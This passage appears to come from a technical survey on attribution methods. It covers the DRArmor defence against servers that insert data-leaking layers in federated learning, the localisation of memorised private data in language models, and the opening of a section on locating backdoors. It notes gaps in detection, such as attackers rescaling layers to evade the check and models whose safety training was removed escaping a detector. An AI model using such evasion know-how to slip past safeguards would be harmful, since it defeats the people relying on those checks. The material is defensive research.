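The error rates are consistent with this explanation. The MNIST network has the lowest false positive rate and is the only one without residual blocks. The CIFAR networks widen from 64 to 256 channels, while the Cats v Dogs and ImageNet networks widen to 512. Each doubling normally requires a skip connection that changes the size of its input, so the two networks with the most errors probably have more of these connections.

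However, width alone could produce nearly the same pattern. The discrepancy score as printed tends to be higher for wider layers, so harmless layers with very different widths should have very different scores. Image size could also contribute, since Cats v Dogs and ImageNet contain larger photographs. The five networks differ in too many ways to separate these causes. A more informative experiment would change one feature at a time, for example by removing the skip connections from the CIFAR-10 network and retraining it.

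A poorly chosen threshold could explain some of the errors, because the plots use 0.5 for every network, but no single threshold could give ImageNet the error rates of CIFAR-10. The check flagged more harmless layers and fewer inserted ones on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. If all scores had been higher on ImageNet, it would have flagged more of both. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss even more inserted layers, and lowering it would do the opposite.

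### False alarms in clean models

The published detection rates all come from models with inserted layers. Most models a client receives are presumably clean, and every flag in a clean model is a false alarm.

At the CIFAR-10 false positive rate of 7.6%, a harmless layer has a 92.4% chance of passing the check. If errors are independent, the chance that all 23 layers pass is 0.924²³, or 16%, so 84% of clean models would trigger at least one false alarm. At the false positive rates for layers inserted at the start, that share would be about 8% for the MNIST network and 99% for the ImageNet network.

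Errors may not be independent, so the share of clean models with a false alarm could be very different. Almost every clean model will have one if the same one or two harmless layers cause nearly all the false alarms, but most will pass if the false alarms are concentrated in a few models. The inserted layers may also affect the scores of the layers around them, in which case clean models could have fewer false alarms than the published rates imply.

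Nandi and colleagues may already have the data to answer this question. In a separate experiment, the attacker inserted layers only in some rounds, so the clients must have received clean models in the others. The paper reports how accuracy changed during this experiment, but not how often the check flagged a layer in a clean round.

Suppose a client takes part in 200 rounds, and the server inserts LoKI layers in one of them. At the CIFAR-10 rates, the client would see about 350 false alarms and fewer than three correct flags, a precision of 0.8%. At the MNIST rates, it would see about 18 false alarms and three correct flags, a precision of 14%. The false positive rate on CIFAR-10 would have to fall from 7.6% to about 0.06% for half of the flags to be correct.

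The general formula is

precision = p · TPR / (p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR),

where p is the share of layers that are bad, TPR is the true positive rate and FPR is the false positive rate. Suppose one layer in 100 is bad, the true positive rate is 75% and the false positive rate is 20%, close to the ImageNet results at the start. Among 10,000 layers, 100 are bad and the check flags 75 of them. It also flags 1,980 of the 9,900 harmless layers. Only 75 of the 2,055 flags are correct, or 3.6%.

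A client could reduce the problem by counting flags and treating a small number as normal. If errors were independent and occurred at the CIFAR-10 rates, 76% of models with inserted layers would have four or more flags, compared with 9% of clean models. Over 200 rounds, a threshold of four flags would still raise about 18 false alarms. The client would also learn only that the model looks suspicious, not which flagged layers are bad.

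### The cost of a stricter threshold

Researchers face the same problem when they look for accidental damage in many layers. *BitFlipScope* (2025) presents a method for finding layers of large language models that have been corrupted by bit flips, errors that change single bits in a computer's memory. The method scales each layer's score so that a threshold can be expressed in standard deviations. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a healthy model below α, the threshold t must satisfy

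t ≥ √(2 · ln(L / α)),

where L is the number of layers. For 23 layers and a 5% chance of a false alarm, this gives 3.5. For 100 layers it gives 3.9, so the threshold rises slowly as models get larger. In practice, the researchers use thresholds of 6 to 8 for models with 20 to 100 layers. The formula does not require the layers' errors to be independent, but it assumes that extreme scores are about as rare among healthy layers as they are in a normal distribution. Nobody has shown that this is true of DRArmor's discrepancy scores.

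A rough calculation shows what DRArmor would lose with a stricter threshold. If the scores of harmless and inserted layers follow normal distributions with the same spread, the published error rates with the inserted layers at the start imply that the two averages are 4.3 standard deviations apart on MNIST, 2.8 on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 on ImageNet.

To limit false alarms to 5% of clean models, the client would need a false positive rate of about 0.6% per layer on MNIST and 0.2% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Under the same assumption, the check would find 97% of inserted layers on MNIST, but only 48% on CIFAR-10 and 9% on ImageNet.

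A single correct flag is enough to warn the client about a model. If the check finds each inserted layer independently of the others, it would flag at least one of the three in 86% of attacked CIFAR-10 models and 25% of attacked ImageNet models. A strict version of DRArmor might therefore be a reasonable warning system on CIFAR-10, even though it would often miss some of the inserted layers, but it would miss most attacks on ImageNet models.

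Scanning more layers does not help if harmless and altered models have similar scores. For example, *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) describes a method in which a low score suggests that somebody has removed a language model's safety training. The method normally examines one selected layer. After it missed two altered models, the researchers scanned most of the layers in both.

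One of the altered models scored at least 4.01 in every layer. The other's lowest score was 3.12, but the clean version of the same model had a lowest score of 3.21, in the same layer. A threshold loose enough to catch the altered model with any margin would also flag the clean one. The researchers recognised this only because they had scanned the clean model for comparison. They also scanned a model that the method had correctly detected, and it scored 1.4 or less in every layer, so the scan worked.

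### Untested models and attacks

DRArmor's published experiments cover only image classifiers built mainly from convolutional layers, not transformers. The smaller standard version of BERT, a transformer language model, has 72 large weight matrices in its 12 main blocks. If DRArmor scored each matrix separately, it would raise between five and six false alarms per clean model at its CIFAR-10 false positive rate, and about 14 at its ImageNet rate for layers at the start. The actual rate could be higher or lower, because relevance in transformers depends on additional rules that DRArmor does not specify.

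Nandi and colleagues describe DRArmor as robust to changes in the attack's architecture because it still finds LoKI's layers at other positions in the network. They report no detection rates for Robbing the Fed, for attacks that only change existing weights, or for a server that rescales its inserted layers to lower their discrepancy scores. The published true positive rates therefore apply only to attackers who don't try to avoid the check.

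No other group appears to have published a replication of DRArmor's error rates. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) also uses attribution to find a suspect layer, but the aim is to let researchers edit the layer most responsible when a corrupted input changes a model's prediction. The method compares attributions for a clean and a corrupted version of the same input. These attributions add up to the same total in every layer, as with conductance, so the method instead estimates how much editing each layer would help. A client could not use this method directly to find LoKI's layers, because LoKI copies ordinary pictures and there is no corrupted input to compare them with.

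## What to do with a flagged layer

On the larger test networks, between 39% and 78% of DRArmor's flags were on harmless layers, so a client should test a flagged layer before acting on it. The client can then hide the layer's update with noise or averaging, remove the layer, or refuse the training round. It has time for any of these because DRArmor runs after local training but before the client sends its update.

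### Confirming the flag

The published procedure has no confirmation step, but a client can add one with little extra work by setting aside some labelled images and comparing the model's loss on them with and without the flagged layer. For LoKI, the client has to bypass all three inserted layers together.

The result should be striking. In the design that Zhao and colleagues describe, all neurons in the first fully connected layer have identical connections to the second. If the neurons' values are h₁, h₂ and so on, the second layer computes

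output = (h₁ + h₂ + …) · v + b,

where v and b are the same for every picture. The rest of the network therefore receives only one number about each picture, the sum of the h values. No classifier can tell 100 kinds of object apart from that. If the server trained the ordinary layers without the module, bypassing it should make the loss much lower.

If disabling the flagged layers lowers the loss, that is strong evidence against them. An unchanged loss proves little, because many harmless residual blocks also contribute almost nothing, and an attacker could add a skip connection that carries the image past the module. A much higher loss means the model needs the layers, but they can still leak information.

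### Adding noise to the layer's update

Nandi and colleagues add random Gaussian noise to the gradients of flagged layers and send all other gradients unchanged. The noise can grow with the client's confidence in the flag:

σ² = σ²_base · (1 + α · c).

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, c is the confidence between 0 and 1, and α controls how much the confidence affects the variance. With a base variance of 0.2 and α = 1, a flag with full confidence (c = 1) gets a variance of 0.4, which raises the standard deviation from 0.45 to 0.63. The paper gives no formula for c.

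When the added noise had a variance of 0.2, people could still recognise objects in the reconstructed pictures. Zhao and colleagues also tested noise against LoKI, adding it to a single client's whole update. The noise stopped all leakage only at a standard deviation of 5, which they say would destroy the model's accuracy. The two noise levels are not directly comparable, because the size of a FedAvg update depends on the learning rate and the experiments used very different learning rates.

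Accuracy is a much smaller concern if the noise affects only an inserted layer, since the task does not depend on that layer. A client that has confirmed the flag could use very strong noise or replace the layer's gradients with zeros. Weak noise makes sense mainly when the flag is doubtful, because the layer may turn out to be useful.

Secure aggregation strengthens the noise because the variances of all clients' noise add up. Zhao and colleagues calculate that 10,000 clients adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 produce as much total noise as one client using a standard deviation of 5. If clients add noise only to the layers they flag, a layer gets this benefit only if other clients flag it too.

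Nandi and colleagues describe the method as based on differential privacy, a formal limit on how much any one example can change what the client sends. Their formula doesn't provide that guarantee, because it sets no limit on the size of a gradient and the client sends the unflagged layers without noise.

### Averaging gradients in blocks

The client can also divide the layer's gradient matrix into square blocks and replace every value with its block's average, a method Nandi and colleagues call pixelation. For example, a block with the values 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.6 becomes four values of 0.3. A fully connected layer with 256 neurons that takes a 32 by 32 colour picture as input has 786,432 weight gradients. Averaging them in blocks of 4 by 4 leaves at most 49,152 different values.

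If each row of the matrix belongs to one neuron, a block also mixes the gradients of neighbouring neurons, which may hold different pictures. LoKI recovers a picture by subtracting one neuron's gradients from its neighbour's, but after this mixing the difference within a block is zero.

In the published examples, block averaging turned the pictures into mosaics of coloured squares. Nandi and colleagues consider it a stronger defence than noise, but they judged this from example pictures and report no separate leakage rate. Block averaging does have a clear advantage over noise when the attack is repeated. If a client trains on the same pictures in 25 attacked rounds, the server can average the 25 noisy copies and reduce the noise to a fifth, but it can't undo block averaging by repeating the attack unless it rearranges the neurons so that different values share a block.

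### Pruning the layer

Pruning removes the flagged layer and connects its neighbours directly. If the output size of one doesn't match the input size of the other, Nandi and colleagues pad the data or add a connecting layer. For instance, a new convolutional layer can turn a 64 by 64 picture with 3 colour channels into the 32-channel input that the next layer takes.

The client then has to train again, because it computed its existing update with the flagged layer still in the model. The new update has a different shape from the server's model, and Nandi and colleagues write that the server silently discards malformed updates. The client could avoid this by sending zeros for the pruned layer and withholding the connecting layer's gradients.

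The table shows the accuracy that Nandi and colleagues measured. They report one combined figure for noise and averaging.

| Dataset | No inserted layers | Noise and averaging, start | Pruning, start | Noise and averaging, deeper | Pruning, deeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.4% | 87.4% | 85.7% | 82.4% | 81.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.2% | 86.8% | 82.3% | 82.9% | 78.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 89.4% | 84.3% | 79.6% | 79.4% | 75.5% |
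| ImageNet | 87.3% | 79.1% | 71.4% | 76.7% | 70.8% |
| Cats v Dogs | 98.1% | 92.3% | 87.2% | 87.0% | 85.3% |

Pruning reduced accuracy more than noise and averaging did in every case. When the inserted layers were at the start of the model, pruning lowered accuracy by an average of 10.2 percentage points, compared with 5.5 for noise and averaging. When the layers were deeper, the losses were 13.1 points for pruning and 9.8 for noise and averaging.

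These losses are surprisingly large, since removing exactly the inserted layers would restore the original model. Nandi and colleagues separately estimated how much false alarms reduced accuracy and how closely the server's copies of pictures resembled the originals when the check missed a layer. They measured resemblance with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical pictures.

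| Dataset | Accuracy lost to false alarms, start | Accuracy lost to false alarms, deeper | SSIM after a miss, start | SSIM after a miss, deeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 points | 0.6 points | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.8 points | 1.4 points | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.1 points | 2.0 points | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| ImageNet | 2.6 points | 4.8 points | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Cats v Dogs | 1.4 points | 2.6 points | 0.20 | 0.26 |

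False alarms account for only part of the lost accuracy. On MNIST, with the inserted layers at the start, they lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, while the total drop was 5.0 points with noise and averaging and 6.7 with pruning. The connecting layers may account for some of the remaining drop after pruning. With noise and averaging, the ordinary layers still trained behind a module that blocks most of the picture, which may have made their updates less useful. The paper does not test either explanation.

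### Why pruning does not guarantee zero leakage

Nandi and colleagues report a leakage rate of 0% after pruning, because the client sends no gradients for a layer it has removed. This holds only if the client has found every leaking layer. If the check misses LoKI's first fully connected layer, pruning the copying layer in front of it only connects the picture more directly to the layer that leaks it.

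Nandi and colleagues consider misses tolerable because a missed layer exposes only its own gradients, although in LoKI those can be enough to reconstruct a picture. They also note that the highest SSIM after a miss was 0.39, below the 0.45 to 0.50 at which they expect a picture to become recognisable. But LoKI's copies are normally almost exact, so such a low score suggests either that the missed layers were mostly harmless to privacy or that the figure is an average over good and bad copies.

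SSIM is also a weak measure of privacy. *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images* (2023) tested whether people could recognise images reconstructed by four attacks on five datasets, and found only a weak correlation between their answers and standard measures such as SSIM. People may therefore still be able to recognise a face or a medical scan when the average SSIM score is low.

A comparison on CIFAR-100 gives a more realistic picture of the remaining leakage. Soteria, one of the other defences, removes selected gradient values.

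| Defence | Leakage rate | Pictures recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.8% | 312 | 92.5% |
| Gaussian noise throughout | 19.5% | 68 | 82.1% |
| Laplace noise throughout | 26.4% | 92 | 80.3% |
| Soteria | 41.8% | 154 | 82.4% |
| DRArmor | 12.2% | 44 | 86.7% |

DRArmor leaked the least and kept the most accuracy of the four defences. Its leakage rate was 37% lower than that of Gaussian noise added throughout the model. In the abstract, Nandi and colleagues claim a reduction of 62.5% compared with existing defences, which is close to the difference of 62.6 percentage points between DRArmor and no defence. They do not give the strength of the noise in the two noise defences, although stronger noise would have lowered both leakage and accuracy.

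The paper also doesn't specify which remedy DRArmor used here. The accuracy loss of 5.8 points is closer to the earlier result for noise and averaging on CIFAR-100 (5.1 points) than to the one for pruning (9.8). Whichever remedy it was, the server still recovered about one picture in eight, whereas it would have recovered none if the client had refused the round.

### Running cost

DRArmor's check adds little time to a training round because it runs only once per round. If a round has 40 iterations, DTD lengthens one of them by 15 to 25%, which adds at most about 0.6% to the round's training time. LRP takes longer on deep networks, and halving the batch size from 128 to 64 slowed all versions by 10 to 20%. But Nandi and colleagues measured these times on a server with a data-centre GPU, not on a phone.

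Confirming a flag takes two forward passes over the pictures that the client set aside. Adding noise or averaging then takes almost no time, but pruning roughly doubles the client's work because the client has to train again.

### Repair or refusal

Refusing the round is the only response that protects the client's data even if the check flagged the wrong layer. Both Carletti et al. and Wang and Li designed their checks for this response. Carletti et al.'s weight check also notifies the server, which helps if an intruder has tampered with the model but warns a dishonest operator that the client has noticed.

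Nandi and colleagues want the client to repair the model and keep taking part. They argue that a client cannot assume the next model will also be malicious. That is true, but the server is the only attacker in their threat model, so the next model comes from the same party. An operator that has inserted a layer to copy private data no longer deserves trust, even if it behaves honestly in the next round.

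Repairing the model also gives the server more chances to attack. On CIFAR-10, DRArmor missed 8.7% of the layers inserted at the start of the model. If that rate applies to the layer that reveals the pictures and the misses are independent, the check would have a 60% chance of missing this layer at least once in ten attacked rounds.

The best argument for repair is that many flags are wrong. A client that refused every flagged model would rarely take part, since about 84% of clean CIFAR-10 models could be flagged. Noise or averaging is therefore a reasonable response to an unconfirmed flag, if the client accepts some risk of a leak.

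Once the client confirms that the server inserted a leaking layer, the client should refuse the round and stay out until someone it trusts explains what happened. In a project with 200 equal clients, one absence removes only 0.5% of a round's data. The loss is larger in a project with ten hospitals, but the client should still withdraw, because it can return later and can't undo the leak of a medical scan.

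### Protection that does not depend on finding the layer

Changes to secure aggregation could protect clients that don't detect the attack. Zhao and colleagues describe one in which the server can decrypt the sum only if all clients received the same model. This would stop the main version of LoKI, which sends each client different kernels, but LoKI also works with identical models, at a slightly lower leakage rate.

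*Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) proposes a protocol that reveals an entry of the summed update only if enough honest clients contributed to it. The main version of LoKI puts each client's pictures in separate entries, so each of those entries has a single contributor and would stay hidden. The server still learns which entries each client filled with non-zero values. The protocol may be less effective against Robbing the Fed, where pictures from many clients activate the same neurons and the server separates them by subtraction.

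### Keeping the scores private

A client that detects an attack may want to publish its attribution scores as evidence, but the scores can reveal private data. In a ReLU network, the basic LRP rule is equivalent to multiplying inputs by gradients, so dividing the relevances by the gradients recovers the inputs. In the earlier example network, dividing (3, 2) by (3, 1) gives the private input, (1, 2). A server that knows the model could do the same if it worked out which neurons were active.

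An attacker can also use attribution maps to infer whether a particular picture was in the training data, which is called membership inference. *DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 15 explanation methods and an attacker who sees only the explanations, and reports up to 74.9% more leakage than earlier work found. LRP and DTD were not among the 15. With the closest method, which multiplies the input by its gradient, the attacker identified 2.4% of the training pictures on CIFAR-10, 24.7% on CIFAR-100 and 46.4% on a set of traffic signs, at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

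These figures probably overstate the usual risk. Ben Hmida and colleagues trained the attack with non-training pictures from a different distribution from the training pictures, so it may partly have learned to tell the two sources apart. When both groups came from the same distribution, the attack identified at most 0.52% of CIFAR-10 training pictures for the seven methods tested. They also reported the best of 20 random seeds.

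Limiting extreme scores, deleting weak ones and adding noise can reduce the leak. For the method that multiplies inputs by gradients, these changes lowered the attacker's success to 0.18% on CIFAR-10 and to zero on the other two datasets. Across all methods, including those the researchers protected by adjusting their settings, leakage fell by 46.5 to 95%.

Other research supports treating explanations as sensitive. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. In one, LRP revealed training-set membership, though generally less than raw gradients did. In another, maps from LRP and similar methods helped attackers reconstruct pictures. *On the antagonism of explainability and privacy* (Müssener, Suntaxi and colleagues, 2026) found that all seven explanation methods it attacked allowed membership inference and four let attackers extract training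 data. The study chose methods whose output contains original data values, so this result applies less directly to relevance scores.

DRArmor's final result is one number per layer, which contains far less information than a map with one value per pixel, but the client doesn't need to share it. To report an attack, the client can send other participants the model it received and identify the suspicious layer, and they can inspect the weights themselves.

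## Finding parameters that store private training data

A model can leak private training data even if nobody has tampered with it. For example, a language model trained on a company's emails may complete "Contact me at" with an employee's real phone number. Retraining without the private text would solve the problem but is expensive, so several groups have used attribution to look for the neurons responsible and switch them off.

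### DEPN

Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DEPN*, called such neurons privacy neurons. They searched the feed-forward parts of a transformer, the pairs of fully connected layers that follow each attention step, because earlier research suggested that transformers store facts there. The procedure has four steps:

1. The owner gives the model a sentence with the private string blanked out and computes the probability that the model fills in that string.
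2. Integrated gradients, with 20 steps between zero and the neuron's usual value, measure each neuron's contribution to this probability.
3. The owner ranks the neurons by score. With several private strings, the owner counts how often each neuron scores highly and picks those with the highest counts.
4. The owner sets the values of the chosen neurons to zero, then measures leakage and performance on other text.

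Most private strings consist of several tokens, so Wu and colleagues add up the relative changes in each token's probability. This is equivalent to attributing the logarithm of the string's probability.

They tested DEPN on BERT-base, which has 36,864 feed-forward neurons, after training it on emails that a US regulator had published while investigating the energy company Enron. DEPN switched off 200 neurons, or about 0.5%. For 20 memorised phone numbers, they measured leakage as

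exposure = log₂(number of possible strings) − log₂(rank of the true string).

With a million possible numbers, the true number has an exposure of about 15.8 if the model ranks it 18th and about 9.8 if the model ranks it 1,140th. The metric for 100 private texts was perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 3 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens.

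| Model | Exposure of phone numbers | Perplexity on private texts | Perplexity on other emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the emails | 15.74 | 2.30 | 3.07 |
| Same model after DEPN | 9.78 | 3.67 | 3.11 |
| Trained with differential privacy | 3.12 | 8.82 | 5.43 |
| Never trained on the emails | 1.58 | 10.05 | 25.23 |

DEPN reduced leakage with almost no loss in the model's performance and took less than 5% of the training time. Differential privacy protected the data much better but made the model worse. For names, Wu and colleagues report that the mean reciprocal rank fell from 1.21 to 1.15. These figures are hard to interpret because a mean reciprocal rank can't exceed 1.

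Their control experiments cast doubt on whether DEPN finds the place where the model stores a number. Switching off 200 random neurons lowered exposure from 15.54 to 12.48, more than half of the drop that DEPN achieved. DEPN's effect also depended on the wording of the prompt. It lowered exposure from 12.52 to 9.77 with "Contact me at", the phrase in the training data, but only from 13.04 to 12.84 with "You can call me at". An attacker who rephrased the prompt this way would have noticed hardly any difference, though Wu and colleagues count the result as robustness because exposure fell for all six prompts they tried.

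DEPN also worked poorly on large amounts of data. When Wu and colleagues switched off 2,000 neurons to protect 1,000 phone numbers, exposure fell only from 8.32 to 8.03, while perplexity on other emails rose from 3.07 to 3.81.

### Mattering for an output and storing information

A neuron can contribute to a private output without storing private information. Suppose neuron A is active whenever a phone number is likely to come next, and raises the scores of all digits. Neuron B is active only after one employee's name, and raises the score of 7, the first digit of her number. Both make her number more likely, so both get a positive attribution score. Switching off A makes every phone number less likely, but B still stores the information about this employee.

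Switching off neurons one at a time can also miss neurons that store private data. If two neurons store the same piece of data, each can look unimportant because the other still supplies it.

### Planting a text and removing one

In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) built one test for each property. To test for storage, they took 156 sentences defining things that became widely known in 2021, after their models' training data ended. For each sentence, they picked 1% of the feed-forward neurons at random and trained only those neurons' outgoing weights until the model memorised the sentence. They then checked how many of these neurons each of five methods found.

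DEPN uses integrated gradients. Zero-out removes one neuron at a time, and Activations multiplies a neuron's value by the size of its outgoing weights. Slimming and Hard Concrete, which Chang and colleagues adapted from methods for shrinking networks, assess all neurons together and learn which small set is enough to reproduce the text. Hard Concrete also pushes each neuron clearly into or out of that set.

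| Method | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion | Pythia, 2.8 billion | Pythia, 6.9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 49.5% | 29.7% | 34.3% | 36.8% |
| Slimming | 48.1% | 19.3% | 37.0% | 39.9% |
| Zero-out | 24.9% | 4.1% | 10.6% | Not tested |
| Integrated gradients | 20.5% | 4.3% | 11.6% | 12.8% |
| Activations | 3.0% | 2.1% | 7.8% | 7.9% |
| Random choice | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

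The table shows the share of planted neurons that each method found when it flagged 1% of all neurons. The number of flags equals the number of planted neurons, so each figure is also the share of flags that were correct. On the largest model, integrated gradients found almost 13 times as many planted neurons as random flagging would, but 87% of its flags were wrong. When the researchers planted each sentence in only 0.1% of that model's neurons and the method flagged 0.1%, it found 29.3% of the planted neurons, perhaps because the information was more concentrated.

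The removal test used texts that the models had memorised during ordinary training, such as quotations, poems, software licences and contact details. There were 505 for each Pythia model and 105 for GPT-2 XL. Chang and colleagues switched off the 0.5% of neurons that a method had flagged for one text, then measured how many percentage points the model's accuracy fell on that text and on the other memorised texts.

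| Method | GPT-2 XL: target / others | Pythia 2.8 billion: target / others | Pythia 6.9 billion: target / others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 57.1 / 4.8 | 53.2 / 10.5 | 57.7 / 14.7 |
| Slimming | 57.8 / 6.4 | 45.1 / 7.0 | 48.7 / 11.3 |
| Zero-out | 46.1 / 4.8 | 25.9 / 2.5 | Not tested |
| Integrated gradients | 40.8 / 3.4 | 30.3 / 2.1 | 32.3 / 4.9 |
| Activations | 29.5 / 4.7 | 25.5 / 6.1 | 26.8 / 8.1 |
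| Random choice | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.2 / 0.2 |

The flagged neurons were clearly more important for the target than for other texts, but they also mattered for related texts. Removing the neurons for one mailing address also damaged the model's recall of other addresses, and removing those for poems, Shakespeare or the Bible affected recall of the other two. Either the methods are imprecise or the model uses the same neurons for related texts. Chang and colleagues leave this open, and the removal test can't settle it because nobody knows which neurons actually store each text.

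The planting test has a known answer, so it can show whether a method finds the place where training wrote the information. But the test is artificial, because ordinary training updates all the weights. Some of the planted neurons may also not be needed to recall the sentence. The removal test uses natural memories, but it shows only which neurons the model needs to reproduce a text from one prompt. Measuring the damage to other texts at least reveals neurons like A.

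### DEPN on newer models

Wu and colleagues' largest model was BERT-large, tiny by current standards. In *Prune the Leaky Neurons*, Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026) tested DEPN on Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. They trained the models on documents containing names, then gave an attacker 50 candidates for each hidden name, so random guessing would succeed 2% of the time. The table shows the attacker's accuracy on legal cases and, in brackets, the factor by which perplexity on new text rose.

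| Model | Unpruned | Random neurons, 1.6% | DEPN | JEPA-Prune, 1.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 26.6% | 25.3% (1.2) | 2.0% (2,033) | 8.6% (5.2) |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 48.5% | 40.2% (1.1) | 3.3% (128) | 26.3% (1.2) |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 42.2% | 35.9% (1.1) | 7.3% (114) | 24.9% (1.2) |

DEPN nearly stopped the leak, but only by severely damaging the models. Switching off just 0.01% of the neurons in the 3-billion-parameter Llama raised its perplexity 114-fold. Those neurons affected almost everything the model wrote, including the private names. Shaaban and Elmahallawy report only one DEPN setting per model and dataset, so a milder setting might have done less damage.

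They point out that a few neurons with very high values can dominate integrated gradients. Their own method, JEPA-Prune, therefore compares two versions of each record, one with the real name and one with a placeholder. It also uses a reference model trained on the same records without the real names. For each version, it computes the neuron's contribution C to the distance between the private model's internal representation and the reference model's. The score is

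specificity = (C_real − C_placeholder) / (|C_real| + |C_placeholder| + ε),

where ε is a small stabilising term. If neuron A contributes 0.9 with the real name and 0.8 with the placeholder, its specificity is about 0.06, ignoring ε. If neuron B contributes 0.3 and 0.05, its specificity is about 0.71. JEPA-Prune would remove B first, although A contributes more.

An attacker could extract 126 names from text generated by the legal Gemma model before this pruning and 9 after it, compared with 80 after random pruning. On a set of synthetic personal records, however, random pruning protected the smallest Llama about as well at a similar perplexity. Pruning neurons for people's names had little effect on leaked locations and organisations.

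### No fixed location

Wu and colleagues found most privacy neurons in the last three of BERT's 12 blocks. In two newer models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, Shaaban and Elmahallawy found that the location depended on the data. For the synthetic personal records, the first half of the layers contained 57% and 74% of the pruned neurons in the two models. For the legal cases, the second half contained 78% and 67%. Between 28% and 41% of the pruned neurons were in attention layers, which neither DEPN nor Chang and colleagues searched.

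Other studies also disagree about the location. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) cites research that links memorisation to the lower layers, and other research that reduced it by deactivating attention in the highest layers. It describes the memory of a whole paragraph as spread over many triggers and entangled with general language ability. *Neural Gate* (2026) examined models that process both images and text, and found that most privacy-related features depend on the sample and its context. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-lingual Privacy Leakage via Language-specific and Universal Privacy Neurons* (2025) used gradient attribution to separate neurons involved in leaks in every language from those specific to one, so a search in English alone could miss neurons specific to other languages.

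Tracking a model through training gives more direct evidence of where it stores data than attributing the finished model's output. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) calculated how much a training step on a text would lower the loss on that text, and which parameters would account for the change. In Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the lower layers were most involved. Intervening on a small set of influential parameters removed the memorisation from the final model. The method needs saved copies of the model from throughout training, and the researchers had to simulate the updates because the original optimiser data was not available.

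### Hidden or removed

A model that stops producing a private text may still contain it. *Finding DoRI* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025) showed this for Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. The original model reproduced 98% of a set of memorised training images from their captions. Two pruning methods, NeMo and Wanda, reduced this to 20% and 0%. The researchers then adjusted the numerical representation of each caption to search for another input that would produce the image, and the pruned models reproduced 99% and 72% of the images. The same search recovered almost no images that the model had not memorised.

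The pruning methods also selected different weights for different inputs that led to the same image. Kowalczuk and colleagues conclude that the memories are not local. When they retrained all the weights against many such inputs instead of pruning, the share of recoverable images fell to 2%.

Knowing exactly which parameters store the data might not help with every kind of removal. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) confined facts about fictitious authors to a random 10% of the feed-forward neurons in models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They then trained the models to forget these facts, changing either those neurons or an equally large random set elsewhere. In 16 comparisons, they found no significant difference between the two approaches in how well the models forgot the facts and kept their other knowledge.

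Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, reached a more favourable view of localisation. They planted the personal data of invented people in known weights of models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, then applied three existing methods for making models forget. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best method had an area under the curve of 0.515, so the weights it changed were almost unrelated to the data's location. A simple method that was given the correct locations scored 0.915. The model treated with this method also leaked the fewest email addresses after further training on other personal data, which can bring forgotten information back.

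These results may be compatible. Lee and colleagues measured what the models produced immediately after forgetting, whereas Boglioni and colleagues also tried to recover the data. So the correct location may matter little for suppressing an answer but more for erasing it. The evidence that it matters for erasing is weaker, because Boglioni and colleagues compared different forgetting methods, not the same method in different places. For numerical data such as phone numbers, one method that ignored the correct locations resisted recovery equally well.

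Some newer methods rely less on finding a single location. *Private Memorization Editing* (2025) computes every layer's contribution to a leaked item and edits the memorised passage itself. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) treats the location as only one input in deciding which parameters to change.

### Localisation and model size

Localisation has not clearly improved with model size. DEPN lowered exposure by 34% in a small BERT, 38% in BERT-base and 58% in BERT-large, which Wu and colleagues present as better protection for larger models. But BERT-large still had an exposure of 7.63 after the edit, higher than the small model's 5.10 before editing.

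In the planting test, integrated gradients did worse on the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia than on the smallest GPT-2, though slightly better than on the smaller Pythia. In the removal test, removing the neurons it selected did more than twice as much damage to other texts in the larger Pythia as in the smaller one (4.9 points, up from 2.1), while the effect on the target hardly changed. Using models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, Lee and colleagues found that forgetting worked better when applied to randomly chosen neurons than to those selected by any of three localisation methods. None of these experiments used a model with more than 8 billion parameters, so they provide no direct evidence about the much larger models that leading companies offer.

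*A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) compared several model families and found that the share of memorised text grows steadily with the logarithm of model size. The attention heads most important for memorisation were distributed differently in each family, so knowing where they are in one family may be of little use for finding them in another.

Boglioni and colleagues suggest that developers who must train on sensitive data could confine its memorisation to parameters chosen in advance, as in the planting experiments. They would then know which parameters to change if they later had to delete the data.

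## Finding backdoored components

A backdoor is harder to locate than a memorised phone number, for which the output to trace is known. Someone looking for a backdoor usually knows neither the trigger that activates it nor the wrong answer it causes. Most backdoor research therefore addresses easier questions than where in the model the backdoor is, so a method's high detection rate may be no evidence that it can locate the backdoor.

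### Three separate questions

Suppose a traffic-sign classifier reads a stop sign as a speed limit whenever the sign has a small yellow square on it. A car maker could check whether a particular camera picture contains a trigger like this, so that the car can ignore the doctored sign, or check whether the classifier has a backdoor at all, so that the maker can reject it before installing it. The maker needs to find the layers or neurons that produce the wrong answer only to repair the model or to work out how somebody tampered with it.

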